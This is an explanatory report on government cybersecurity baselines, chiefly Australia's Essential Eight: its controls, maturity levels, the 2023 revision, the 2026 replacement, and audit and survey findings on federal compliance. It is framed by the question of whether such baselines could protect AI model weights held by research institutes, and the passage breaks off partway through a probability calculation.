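# Mandatory cybersecurity baselines for government research agencies in Australia, Japan and South Korea, and whether they could protect AI model weights

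## What is a mandatory security baseline, and how is compliance checked?

A mandatory cybersecurity baseline is a minimum set of security measures that a government requires every body in a group to implement, regardless of what the body does or holds. Australia, Japan and South Korea each impose baselines on their public sectors, including some public research institutes. Australia's baseline is the Essential Eight, which consists of eight groups of measures. Japan has common standards for its ministries and for independent administrative agencies, the public corporations that include its large national research institutes. In South Korea, the National Intelligence Service (NIS) sets the requirements and inspects the bodies that must meet them.

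Mandatory security baselines are meant to protect government networks in general. Some research institutes may also come to hold the weights of advanced AI models, which a foreign state might try to steal. How much a baseline would help against such an attacker is an open question. It depends on what the baseline requires, whether agencies comply, and what kind of attacker the baseline was designed to stop.

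### Baselines, controls and risk

A baseline is made up of controls, which are specific security measures that one person can carry out and another can check. Examples include installing a vendor's fix for a critical flaw in an online service within 48 hours, and recording what administrators do on a server. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *control baseline* as a predefined set of controls assembled for the protection needs of a group, an organisation or a community. The Essential Eight is a list of eight measures written by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency. In its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), ASD calls them "a minimum set of preventative measures" and tells organisations to add to them where their circumstances require it.

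Risk-based security instead starts with what an organisation holds and who might want it. A baseline would require a weather office and a weapons laboratory alike to install urgent patches within 48 hours, make staff log in with a second proof of identity, and keep tested backups. But the weather office publishes most of what it knows and worries more about an outage than a theft, while the laboratory holds designs that foreign intelligence services would spend years trying to get. Under risk-based security, the weather office might spend its money on spare servers, and the laboratory might take its design computers off the internet, vet everyone with access and search people at the door.

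Governments still have practical reasons for preferring a common minimum. Risk-based security asks each body to judge its own value to an attacker, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) warns in *Cyber Security*, a digest of lessons from its audits, that some bodies lack the expertise to do so. A common list is also much easier to check, because every body answers the same questions. But a list modest enough for the weather office would leave the laboratory underprotected, and one strict enough for the laboratory would use up the weather office's budget.

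Most real schemes therefore mix the two approaches. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems (impact is roughly the harm a breach would do), and gives guidance on tailoring each one to the organisation. ASD grades the Essential Eight in maturity levels and advises organisations to choose a target level based on how desirable they are to attackers and how much they depend on keeping their data confidential. The Australian government has made Maturity Level 2 compulsory for federal bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, but they may aim higher if they judge that the threat warrants it.

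No list of controls fits every machine, so baselines need a way to handle exceptions. A compensating control is a substitute measure that a body uses in place of a listed one. ASD requires it to give equivalent protection, while NIST accepts "equivalent or comparable" protection. ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an organisation has a low-risk Windows server that it cannot patch. It plans to retire the server within two months, makes a named person responsible for the risk and protects the server with strong compensating controls, so the assessor passes it. In the second, an organisation has a cloud service without multi-factor authentication (a login that takes two or more proofs of identity). It decides that turning this on would take too much effort and provoke complaints, and simply accepts the risk, so the assessor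 fails it. ASD also expects an appropriate authority to formally approve every exception, for no more than a year at a time.

Substitution can work when done properly. ANAO found that the Reserve Bank of Australia and the submarine builder ASC had adopted the Essential Eight, although neither had to follow the federal policy. Where they could not implement a required measure, they assessed the risk and devised substitutes that met the measure's purpose. But whether a substitute works "equally well" is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on who makes it.

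### Four ways of checking

Any check is only as good as its evidence. ASD sorts evidence into four grades:

- Excellent: the assessor tries the control out, for instance by attempting to run a test program that the system ought to block.
- Good: the assessor reads the settings on the live system.
- Fair: the assessor reads a copy of the settings, such as a report or a screenshot.
- Poor: the assessor has a written policy, or someone's word in an interview.

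ASD regards interviews and screenshots as always inferior to automated tools, partly because a tool can examine many machines while a screenshot shows one. A body fails a whole strategy if any control in that strategy is ineffective and has no adequate substitute, and it does not reach the level if it fails any strategy.

Self-assessment, in which a body reports on its own compliance, takes the fewest resources of any check. Australian bodies bound by the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the policy that makes the Essential Eight compulsory, assess themselves every year and report to their minister and the Department of Home Affairs, which publishes the overall results in reports such as the *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25*. Staff know their own body's systems best, and the method can cover every body every year, but staff may rate their own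 work too favourably. ANAO's *Administration of the Revised Protective Security Policy Framework*, an audit of physical security, calls this "optimism bias" and faults the Attorney-General's Department, which then ran the framework, for advising the government on the basis of reports it had not verified. Staff may also mistake written policies for protection. ANAO found that several bodies had written policies and procedures to satisfy the cyber rules without putting the measures themselves in place. Such documents are the poorest evidence on ASD's scale.

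The body that wrote the rules can check compliance by asking every agency the same detailed questions. ASD runs such a survey each year and reports the results to Parliament. For *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), 94 per cent of federal bodies responded, so ASD can see which controls cause trouble across government and revise the rules accordingly. But ASD relies mostly on what the bodies report about themselves, so the survey has much of the weakness of self-assessment. ASD partly makes up for this by scanning every body's internet-facing systems each quarter, checking, for example, the encryption of websites and email servers. These scans do not depend on the bodies' candour, but they cannot show how a body has configured its internal network or who holds administrator rights, and they cover only the internet-facing servers that ASD has located. Between 2024 and 2025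 the measured share of servers with effective website encryption fell by 3 per cent, which ASD attributes mostly to having found more of the badly encrypted ones. ASD also withholds the names of individual bodies, saying that attackers could use them, so members of parliament can learn from the survey about problems across government but not which institutes have them.

An inspection is a check by a security authority that can demand access to a body's systems and premises. South Korea relies on this method through the NIS. Inspectors can test controls directly and, if their authority also gathers intelligence, look for techniques that foreign attackers are currently using. Such an authority may know of an intrusion before the victim does. However, an inspection covers only a sample, and the body may have prepared for it. The findings usually stay inside the executive, so outsiders can't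 easily judge how thorough the inspector was. An inspector that also wrote the rules has a conflict of interest when a body that passed inspection later loses its data.

In an audit, an independent auditor gathers evidence and reports to someone other than the body being examined. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing*, the standard of the international organisation of national audit offices, lists three parties to an audit: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users. The intended users distinguish an audit from an inspection. In Australia they include Parliament and the public, for whom the Auditor-General provides independent reports, according to ANAO's *Management of Cyber Security Supply Chain Risks* (2022). Auditors can also check a self-assessment against evidence. ANAO's *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* did this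 for three bodies that had claimed full implementation of at least one mandatory strategy, and found that two of them had overstated their implementation. ANAO's *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services* examined whether the department had assessed its essential risks, had implemented suitable controls and had good grounds for believing that the controls worked. The department had not fully implemented the Essential Eight, and its compensating controls did not cover the full extent of the risk, according to techpartner.news' *ANAO finds weaknesses in Department of Parliamentary Services’ cybersecurity posture*.

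But audits are slow and few. The auditors who checked those three claims examined seven bodies in all, when 98 were filing self-assessments. Auditors also don't publish everything they find. After ASD advised that adversaries use published weaknesses to choose targets, ANAO included less technical detail in that report than in earlier ones and gave the rest to the bodies concerned.

### Compliance is not security

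All four methods mainly check whether a body meets the rule. People often confuse this with two other questions. The first is whether the rule is strong enough to stop the attacker it is meant to stop, which no visit to a single institute can settle. The second is whether a particular body would withstand a particular attacker, which depends on the rule, how well the body follows it, and much that the rule doesn't cover.

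Australia's results for multi-factor authentication show how much the first two can differ. In the 2022–23 financial year, 54 per cent of federal bodies reached Maturity Level 2 for this control. A year later, 23 per cent did. ASD attributes the fall to its own revision of the rule in November 2023. The earlier version had not specified which proofs of identity counted, and some bodies had met it with security questions and other weak methods. The new version required a login method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks a user into giving away a password. Bodies had therefore complied in good faith with a requirement that ASD later considered too weak. Anyone who read only the compliance figures would have thought government logins were safer in the first year than in the second.

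A body can break the rule and still have real defences. When ANAO tested the claims of the Future Fund Management Agency, which manages Australia's sovereign wealth fund, it found that the agency had not fully implemented the four strategies then compulsory. The auditors did not rate the agency cyber resilient overall, but they called it "internally resilient" because it could detect an incident and recover from one.

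The reverse case, in which a body meets every requirement and is still breached, matters more for a research institute with something worth stealing. ASD warns that even Maturity Level 3, the highest grade in its Essential Eight, will not stop attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort in a target. ASD also designed the Essential Eight for internet-connected information technology networks, not for operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), so an institute could reach Level 3 without anyone assessing the control system of its research reactor. Testing whether a body would withstand a given attacker requires someone to imitate that attacker with comparable skill and patience, and none of the four checks routinely does this.

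### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Training takes a great deal of computing, data and skilled work, and the weights hold the result. The program that runs them is short by comparison, and its general design is often public. Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model on suitable hardware, train it further for other purposes and remove restrictions that the developer built in, without paying for the original training. The owner still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. At two bytes per number, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A public research institute might hold weights because it trained a model on a national supercomputer, because a company lent it one for testing, or because its scientists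 adapted one for their own field. Only unpublished weights need protection from theft. For these, RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five Security Levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the protection should stop.

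## What does Australia's Essential Eight require?

The Essential Eight grew out of a shorter list, the Top Four, which required federal agencies to control which programs could run, patch applications, patch operating systems and restrict administrator privileges. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* traces the Top Four to 2012, and Innitor, a security vendor, says it became mandatory in April 2013. ASD published the full eight in 2017, adding multi-factor authentication, limits on Microsoft Office macros, hardening of everyday applications, and regular backups. Since 1 July 2022, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, every non-corporate Commonwealth entity (a federal body that is legally part of the Commonwealth) has had to reach Maturity Level 2 for all eight.

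### What each strategy blocks

An intruder typically has to get into a network, run a program there, gain an administrator's rights, and then steal or destroy something. The eight strategies obstruct different steps.

Patching applications closes known flaws before intruders can exploit them. An agency can only patch what it knows it has, so it must run an automated search for devices on its network at least once a fortnight. It must also scan for missing patches, daily for online services and weekly for office software, browsers, email programs and PDF readers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2021) defines an online service as anything directly reachable over the internet, including a cloud service or the agency's own firewall. The agency must remove any of these products that the vendor no longer supports, because they will receive no more patches.

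Patching operating systems applies the same routine to Windows, Linux and the software inside network devices. Flaws in this software may let an intruder break into an exposed server, or let someone already inside turn an ordinary account into an administrator's.

Multi-factor authentication stops an intruder from logging in with only a stolen or guessed password. One proof of identity must be something the user has, such as a phone or a security key (a small device that verifies the user electronically). A fingerprint counts only if it unlocks such a device.

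Restricting administrator privileges limits the damage an intruder can do after taking over an account. Administrators can switch off defences, create accounts and erase logs, so each must keep a separate account for administrative work. Unless explicitly authorised, that account cannot access email or the web. If an administrator opens a malicious attachment, it therefore runs with an ordinary user's rights.

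Application control allows computers to run only software that the agency has approved, so a malicious program that reaches a laptop should not start. At Level 1, it covers the workstation folders where downloads and attachments usually land. Level 2 extends it to every other folder and to internet-facing servers.

The Essential Eight restricts macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, because they are a common way to run malicious code when somebody opens a file such as a fake invoice. Agencies must disable macros for everyone without a business need for them and block all macros in files from the internet. The block depends on a tag that Windows attaches to downloaded files, and ASD acknowledges that an intruder can persuade a user to remove the tag.

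User application hardening disables features of browsers, Office and PDF readers that attackers misuse. Browsers must not load advertisements or run Java from the internet, but they may run JavaScript, because most websites depend on it. At Level 2, Office must not launch other programs, create executable files or insert code into running programs, which limits the harm a malicious document can do if it gets past the macro rules.

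Regular backups let an agency recover data that an intruder has destroyed or encrypted. The agency must practise restoring them, and at Level 2 ordinary users and most administrators must be unable to change or delete them. Backups do not help against theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

From Level 2 upwards, four of the strategies (multi-factor authentication, administrator privileges, application control and application hardening) also include logging rules. The agency must centrally collect records of events such as logins and administrator activity, protect them from tampering, and report incidents to ASD as soon as possible. It must also analyse the logs of internet-facing servers "in a timely manner", which ASD interprets as whatever is reasonably practicable with the resources available.

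### The attacker behind each level

ASD bases the maturity levels on attackers' methods and persistence. At Level 1, it assumes an attacker who is looking for any victim and uses widely available tools, such as a published exploit (a ready-made way to take advantage of a flaw) against an unpatched server, or passwords stolen from another site. An organisation that cannot withstand this attacker is at Level 0. ASD's cyber centre had dropped Level 0 but brought it back as the government prepared to make the model compulsory, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*.

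ASD describes the Level 2 attacker as only modestly more capable than the Level 1 attacker. Level 2 attackers choose targets more carefully, work to make their phishing messages convincing to particular staff, and try to bypass weak multi-factor authentication. Their methods are still well known, and they are still fairly careful about how much time and money they spend on any one target.

By Level 3, attackers rely much less on public tools. They study an organisation's particular defences and adapt to them, exploit old software and poor monitoring, and use new exploits soon after they become public. They may steal the token that a computer stores after a successful login, which lets them impersonate the user without logging in. Once inside, they look for administrators' credentials, move to other parts of the network and cover their tracks.

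These describe behaviour, and ASD advises organisations not to read them as types of attacker. A group capable of advanced methods may use basic ones when they are enough. A foreign intelligence service that tries leaked passwords on a research agency's email is behaving as Level 1 describes. Level 1 measures may well stop that attempt, but they may not stop the same service if it cares enough about the target to return with better methods.

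ASD generally advises that Level 1 may suit small and medium businesses, Level 2 large enterprises, and Level 3 critical infrastructure and organisations in high-threat environments. Federal bodies must meet at least Level 2, the level ASD suggests for large enterprises.

### Patching, logins and administrators at each level

The appendices to the maturity model set out every requirement. The most exact deadlines are for patching, and the shortest of these apply to flaws that the vendor rates as critical or that have a working exploit.

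| What the agency must patch | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services; operating systems of internet-facing servers and network devices | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise two weeks | Same | Same |
| Office software, browsers, email programs, PDF readers, security products | Two weeks | Two weeks | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise two weeks |
| Other applications | No deadline | One month | One month |
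| Operating systems of workstations, internal servers and internal network devices | One month | One month | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise one month |
| Drivers and firmware (the software that runs hardware components) | No deadline | No deadline | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise one month |

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 adds only one deadline, for less common applications, but Level 3 adds much more. An agency at Level 2 may leave an internal file server unpatched for a month, even while intruders are exploiting the flaw elsewhere, whereas at Level 3 it has two days. All the deadlines depend on the vendor releasing a patch or other fix, so they do not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

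Level 1 requires multi-factor authentication for online services, chiefly those that handle sensitive data, and a password plus a one-time code is enough. Level 2 also requires it when ordinary staff and administrators log in to the agency's own systems, and the method must resist phishing. One-time codes do not, because a user can type one into a fake website and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. Smart cards, security keys and passkeys (login credentials stored on a device) avoid this because the user has no code to type. Government websites must offer customers a phishing-resistant option at Level 2 and require them to use one at Level 3.

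Level 3 also requires phishing-resistant authentication for data repositories, where an organisation stores data and makes it available to users. At Level 2, someone who has logged in to the network may be able to open a repository without proving their identity again.

The rules first require separate accounts for administrators and a check of each request for privileged access. At Level 2 the agency must also withdraw that access after 45 days without use, and after 12 months unless someone confirms that the person still needs it. Administrators must connect through a jump server, an intermediate machine that handles all administrative connections. Passwords for emergency accounts and accounts used by software must be unique and unpredictable, and ASD expects them to have at least 30 characters.

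Level 3 adds just-in-time administration, which gives people administrator rights only for the duration of a task. It also requires specially secured workstations for administrative work and Windows features that protect stored credentials. Level 3 is the only level that requires an agency to limit all privileged access to what each person's duties require. Level 2 applies that rule only to privileged accounts allowed to use online services. An agency could therefore reach Level 2 while giving staff far more privileged access than their duties require, as long as it checked each request and kept the approvals current.

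Much of what Level 3 adds to Level 2 applies inside the network. For example, if a research agency keeps unpublished results on an internal server, Level 2 requires it to patch the server's operating system within a month and make users log in with a phishing-resistant method. Only Level 3 also requires it to control which programs run on that server and to analyse the server's logs. An intruder who gets past the outer defences of a Level 2 agency could therefore work on the server unnoticed for some time.

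### How the score works

An organisation's overall level is the lowest level it reaches in any of the eight strategies. ASD reasons that the strategies complement one another, so strength in one does not make up for a gap elsewhere. VMIA, the Victorian government's insurer, told its clients that ASD recommended implementing the strategies as a package in an earlier revision of the model. An organisation should bring all eight to one level before it starts on the next.

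An organisation can still reach a level if its exceptions are documented and approved. If the assessor finds a compensating control unsuitable, that strategy drops to the next level down for which it qualifies, or to zero. Under ASD's rules, an organisation that leaves out a whole strategy and merely accepts the risk, or insures against it, scores zero both for that strategy and overall.

Suppose an invented agency, the Coastal Survey, has 400 staff and must reach Level 2. An assessor puts it at Level 2 for patching applications, restricting administrator privileges, application hardening and backups. It is at Level 3 for macros, because it allows only macros digitally signed by a trusted publisher and meets the other Level 3 requirements for them. The three remaining strategies are application control, patching operating systems and multi-factor authentication.

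The first problem is an old server that collects tide readings. Its operating system no longer receives patches, so the model requires the Survey to replace it. The Survey has cut all of the server's connections except one, which is monitored, obtained written approval for the exception and ordered a replacement due in eight months. The assessor tests the arrangement, finds that it provides equivalent protection and rates the Survey at Level 2 for patching operating systems.

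Application control is harder for the Survey because its scientists write new programs every day and nobody could approve each one in time. The Survey allows only approved programs on all ordinary computers and gives the scientists separate machines for their own code, with no access to email, the web or the office network. The assessor also accepts this, though another assessor might not.

For multi-factor authentication, the remaining strategy, staff log in with a password and a six-digit code from a phone, which is enough for Level 1 but not Level 2. The Survey's overall result is therefore Level 1, although the other seven strategies are at Level 2 or above. The Survey then issues security keys to all staff, offers its website customers a phishing-resistant login and sets up the required logging. These changes raise its overall result to Level 2, with both exceptions still in place.

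Suppose the director had found the scientists' separate machines too expensive, abandoned application control across the agency, signed a memo accepting the risk and bought cyber insurance. The Survey would be at Level 0 overall, the same as an agency that had done nothing.

Omitting a strategy sharply lowers an agency's overall maturity level, but approved exceptions may not. An agency with forty exceptions can have the same Level 2 rating as an agency with none. That difference would matter to an intruder, because each exception marks a machine whose protection depends on someone's judgement that a substitute control was good enough.

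### The November 2023 revision

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) last raised the requirements substantially in November 2023. Its *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2023) explains that ASD put more weight on urgent patching because of its assessment of how long attackers take, on average, to exploit a new flaw. ASD was most concerned about flaws that let an attacker bypass a login and gain administrator access, or run code remotely without any user action.

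IDM reports that, besides requiring phishing-resistant logins, ASD changed the Level 2 rules on application control and backups. The application control rules now require a yearly review of what the agency allows and the use of Microsoft's blocklist of legitimate programs that an intruder can misuse to get round application control. Without the blocklist, an agency might approve everything that comes with Windows, including some programs that an intruder could misuse.

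Agencies now set backup priorities by business criticality, meaning how much their work depends on the data. This is sensible for recovery planning, but it ranks data by the harm of losing it, which can be quite different from the harm of someone else obtaining a copy. For example, a research agency might manage for weeks without an old set of design files that would be valuable to a foreign competitor.

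ASD added the new requirements to the existing levels, a practice agencies had complained about for years. Chris Horlyck, who heads cyber security resilience at ASD's cyber centre, conceded to iTnews that the practice had made organisations appear to go backwards when their security had not deteriorated. If ASD had left Level 2 unchanged while attackers improved, agencies would have kept their scores but lost some of the protection.

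The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) said when it announced the revision that the model is updated annually. But the structure of the eight strategies and their levels stayed the same until mid-2026, according to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026).

### The limits that ASD states

ASD says that measures other than the Essential Eight may better suit mobile devices, as well as operational technology. In 2026 Horlyck identified cloud services as another environment the model was not designed for. ASD wrote the model for equipment on an organisation's own premises, when cloud services were still new, and its controls do not fit well where a provider and a customer share responsibility for security. A research body that rents its computing from a cloud company would have this problem.

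The more serious limit for an organisation with something worth stealing is that even Level 3, the highest level, is designed for attackers who invest only "some effort" in getting round a particular target's defences. ASD warns that Level 3 will not stop more determined attackers. Organisations that expect them have to use ASD's longer list of mitigation strategies and its Information Security Manual, a much larger catalogue of controls.

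The eight strategies make it harder for attackers to get into a network and gain control of it, but none directly restricts copying large amounts of data out. They also do not cover staff vetting or building security, which other parts of the PSPF address.

### The replacement in 2026

ASD is now replacing the model. On 15 June 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) opened a consultation on a successor, which it launched on 15 October as ASD Essentials. *ASD Essentials* starts with three chapters, on enterprise IT, operational technology and cloud services. The first develops the Essential Eight further, and the other two cover environments that the Essential Eight was not designed for.

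ASD Essentials changes the scoring more than the subject matter. It has no single overall level, as iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports. Organisations will instead report on each area separately, such as identity services or internet-facing systems, and support their ratings with evidence such as independent tests and simulated exercises. ASD sets out phases for putting the framework in place, but says reaching a phase "describes implementation scope, not how secure the organisation is". Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) refers to separate maturity ratings for each area, which fits poorly with ASD's wording.

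ASD also now specifies outcomes, rather than controls as in the Essential Eight, and lets organisations choose how to achieve those outcomes. It groups business functions and assets by risk, and Horlyck said the series would put more emphasis on protecting an organisation's most valuable assets. This moves the scheme some way from a uniform baseline towards risk-based security. The change should help a laboratory with valuable data if it judges its own risk well. However, assessors will have fewer fixed requirements to test, and agencies may become harder to compare.

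The old rules remain in force for now. ASD has told organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce a change, and it will maintain both frameworks during the transition. In June, Horlyck expected ASD to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about 12 months and to retire it in about 24. By October the government had not decided when the new framework would become mandatory, and iTnews reported that agencies would be assessed against both in 2027. ASD says existing work will count towards the new framework, but it advises organisations to check their old controls against the new requirements before treating them as equivalent.

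## How far have Australian government bodies complied?

Most Australian federal bodies have not reached the cybersecurity level that the government sets for its departments and agencies. In 2025, three years after Maturity Level 2 became compulsory for non-corporate bodies, ASD reported that 22 per cent of federal bodies had reached it. Compliance was also poor under the earlier rule, which covered only the Top Four. Auditors examined 14 bodies between 2014 and 2018 and found that four complied.

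ANAO audits only a few government bodies, which it does not choose at random, while ASD's surveys cover nearly all government bodies but rely on self-reporting. The standard also changed several times over the period, so figures from different years need to be compared carefully.

### The first audits, 2014 to 2018

ANAO's first audit of the Top Four, published in June 2014, found that none of the seven bodies it examined had implemented all four strategies. Three of them, the tax office, the customs service and the Department of Human Services, then assured a parliamentary committee that they would comply during 2016. ANAO reported in March 2017 that only Human Services had done so. Between these two reports, ANAO examined four other bodies and found that the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the agriculture department complied, while the Australian Federal Police and the industry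 department did not.

The Australian National Audit Office recounts these results in *Cyber Resilience* (2018), the report on its fourth audit, which covered the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia. The auditors assessed several controls under each of the Top Four strategies and combined the results into a score for that strategy. They also examined more general controls, such as limits on who could access databases and rules on who had to approve system changes. They called a body "cyber resilient" if it did well on both, "internally resilient" if only its general controls were sound, and "vulnerable" if it failed on both.

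Only the Treasury complied with the Top Four and was cyber resilient. It finished extending application control to its servers in February 2018, during the audit. The National Archives had told the government that it met all four requirements, but the auditors found that it met two. It installed fewer than a fifth of critical operating-system patches on its servers within the required 48 hours, and some servers ran systems that no longer received patches. Geoscience Australia met none of the four requirements.

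By its 2018 audit, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had found four of 14 bodies compliant, or 29 per cent. In their own reports for 2016–17, 60 per cent of non-corporate bodies claimed to comply. Overstated claims like that of the National Archives probably account for some of the difference, although the Treasury and Geoscience Australia had both reported their position accurately. The choice and timing of audits may also have contributed. ANAO chose the three bodies in the 2018 audit for the character and sensitivity of their information, and it first audited half of the 14 in 2014, barely a year after the rule took effect.

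Even accurate reports rested on weak evidence. The Treasury and the National Archives could not produce the evidence behind their self-assessments, and most of the assessment reports the three bodies used were more than six months old. The maturity model of the time was not a reliable check either. A body could reach the recommended level for application control with only one of the policy's five compulsory controls for that strategy in place. It could omit the control that stopped users from bypassing application control, and the auditors thought this omission would undermine the whole strategy.

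### What the auditors found at Geoscience Australia

Geoscience Australia, the government's earth science agency, advises on natural resources, provides tsunami warnings, and monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests. The audit of the agency is the most detailed public account of how an Australian research agency has handled the mandate.

The Australian National Audit Office found that the agency had no application control in place. The agency installed some patches monthly and never installed others. It installed most critical patches between seven and 30 days after release, although both the government's rule and the agency's contract with its IT provider set a limit of 48 hours. It had little visibility of who had access to its non-Windows application servers or what they were doing there. It had also not properly implemented access controls on its databases and operating systems, so the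 auditors rated it vulnerable to external attacks and internal breaches.

Some of its other defences were better. The agency backed up important data daily and restored its backups to a test system every month, which neither the Treasury nor the National Archives did. Staff connecting remotely and administrators of critical cloud systems needed a second proof of identity.

The agency's managers already knew about the main problem, because ASD had assessed the agency in July 2016 and found that it did not comply with the compulsory strategies. The chief executive accepted the risk, and the agency did not reassess its cyber risks or plan any improvements until 2017. An agency could truthfully report that it was breaking the rule and carry on as before, because the annual reports went to ministers and the Attorney-General's Department but were not public, and ASD did not use them to decide where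 to follow up.

The auditors blamed a culture of "scientific independence", which the agency had allowed to override security. They also linked its low spending on security to its "modest understanding" of its role in national disasters. An agency that thinks of itself mainly as a publisher of science may not see why anyone would attack it. Its researchers may also have good reasons to object to controls that stop them running their own programs.

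Geoscience Australia accepted the findings. A new leadership team had begun working towards compliance by late 2018, with application control for its critical systems. The audit is now eight years old and may not describe the agency today. ASD and Home Affairs publish only combined results for government, so readers can't tell from their reports whether the plan worked.

### Testing the self-assessments

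ANAO's 2021 audit covered seven bodies and found that none had implemented all of the Top Four. Of three of those bodies, two had overstated their compliance. ANAO counted a strategy as fully implemented only if it met Maturity Level Three of the model then in force, which had different requirements from today's Level 3.

The Attorney-General's Department, which collected every other body's self-assessment, was one of the two bodies that overstated their compliance. It claimed to have fully implemented the strategy for patching operating systems, but had not. ANAO told it to document the risk whenever it left out a required patch, and to plan how to manage that risk.

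The other was the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which disputed the finding. ANAO judged that it had not fully restricted administrator privileges, and asked it to document that the people who approve privileged access had confirmed each user still needed it. The department replied that it had a checking process in line with ASD's manual, and that ASD encouraged agencies to choose controls according to risk. ANAO answered that the department could not provide evidence that one of the required controls worked. Without that evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether the checks were effective or whether any administrator had access they should not have had.

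The 2021 audit also found some progress. Six of the seven bodies had reported that they had not fully implemented the Top Four. Five of these six had plans to improve, and the Attorney-General's Department was again the exception. Three of the six had not set a date for reaching their target level.

The share of non-corporate bodies that reported fully implementing the cyber policy fell from 60 per cent in 2016–17 to 28 per cent in 2018–19. Over the same period, the Attorney-General's Department revised the policy and replaced the choice between "compliant" and "non-compliant" with four maturity levels. The fall may simply reflect that these changes made full implementation harder to claim. The share was 24 per cent in 2021–22, the last year before all eight strategies became compulsory, according to ANAO.

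Compliance was no better in another ANAO review, which measured the finance and human resources systems of 18 agencies, including Defence, Home Affairs and the tax office, against the Essential Eight. FST Media reports that only one agency had applied the guidelines in full. The review was part of ANAO's regular work on the financial controls of major federal bodies, so ANAO did not select the agencies for the sensitivity of their data.

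AUSTRAC complied with the Top Four in 2016, but a 2024 ANAO audit found its cybersecurity controls, and those of Services Australia, only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance*. The two audits applied different tests, so AUSTRAC's security may not have declined.

### The Department of Parliamentary Services

ANAO found in 2026 that the Department of Parliamentary Services fell short of the required standard on seven of the eight strategies, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. The department provides IT to 4,817 users, including members of parliament and their staff, and manages 10,951 devices.

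The department's poor records made it harder to close the gaps in its compensating controls. It had not finished identifying its key systems, and its inventories of important information and risks were out of date. Without a complete list of its systems, a body cannot be sure that a compensating control covers every machine that needs it. The department had also approved new systems whose risks exceeded its own stated limit. The group responsible for coordinating its security work did not meet during the 12 months the auditors examined.

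A state-sponsored attacker had already broken into the parliamentary network in 2019. The department later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had implemented all of the Top Four by then but not the full Essential Eight, according to iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall*. Only the Top Four were compulsory at the time, so if the department's account was accurate, it was meeting the mandate when the attacker got in.

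The 2026 audit did find one improvement in the department's reporting. The department had little evidence for its earlier self-assessments, but it tested its controls for the 2024–25 one. It agreed to both of ANAO's recommendations, began a review of its security governance in December 2025 and will receive money from the 2026–27 budget for a project to make the network more secure.

State governments have had similar trouble. New South Wales policy also mandates the Essential Eight, but an audit found in 2025 that agencies had met only 31 per cent of the policy's controls for protecting data, according to Information Age's *Parliament House fails key cyber benchmarks*.

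### ASD's surveys

All 101 active non-corporate bodies answered ASD's survey in 2025, as did 79 of the 91 corporate bodies and Commonwealth companies, for which the survey is voluntary. The table shows the percentage of responding bodies that reported reaching Level 2 or higher, for financial years ending in June.

| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64 | 68 | 81 |
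| Regular backups | 70 | 59 | 67 |
| Patch operating systems | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Patch applications | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| User application hardening | 48 | 37 | 49 |
| Application control | 57 | 36 | 48 |
| Restrict administrator privileges | 40 | 31 | 46 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54 | 23 | 34 |
| All eight strategies | 25 | 15 | 22 |

Compliance is lower for multi-factor authentication (34 per cent) than for macro controls (81 per cent), probably because multi-factor authentication takes more work to introduce. An agency can block most macros by changing a central setting, but to introduce phishing-resistant logins it has to give every user a security key or something similar and adapt or replace any system that doesn't support it.

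The fall in 2024 followed ASD's November 2023 revision, which made Level 2 harder to reach. For example, ASD moved Microsoft's blocklist from Level 3 to Level 2, so a body that didn't use the list lost its Level 2 rating for application control, even if it blocked the same programs as before.

Scores recovered in 2025, when ASD did not change the rules. Every strategy scored higher than in 2024, and only multi-factor authentication, application control and backups remained below their 2023 levels. ASD attributes these three shortfalls to its earlier revision of the rules.

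The overall score understates the recovery. Adding up the eight percentages for each year shows that the average body had 4.2 strategies at Level 2 in 2023, 3.5 in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. The average was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023, even though the requirements were stricter. Fewer bodies met all eight because the new login rule was so hard to satisfy.

### What the 22 per cent figure implies

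A body's overall level is its lowest level in any strategy, so the overall rate in 2025 could not have been higher than 34 per cent, the rate for the weakest strategy. In 2023, the weakest strategy was restricting administrator privileges, at 40 per cent. In all three years, the overall rate was a little under two-thirds of the rate for the weakest strategy, so the drop from 25 to 15 per cent is about what one would expect when the weakest strategy falls from 40 to 23 per cent.

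The overall rate could also have been much lower than 22 per cent. Suppose that a body's success in one strategy had no bearing on its success in another. The chance of passing all eight would then be the product of the eight rates for 2025:

0.81 × 0.67 × 0.62 × 0.56 × 0.49 × 0.48 × 0.46 × 0.34 ≈ 0.007

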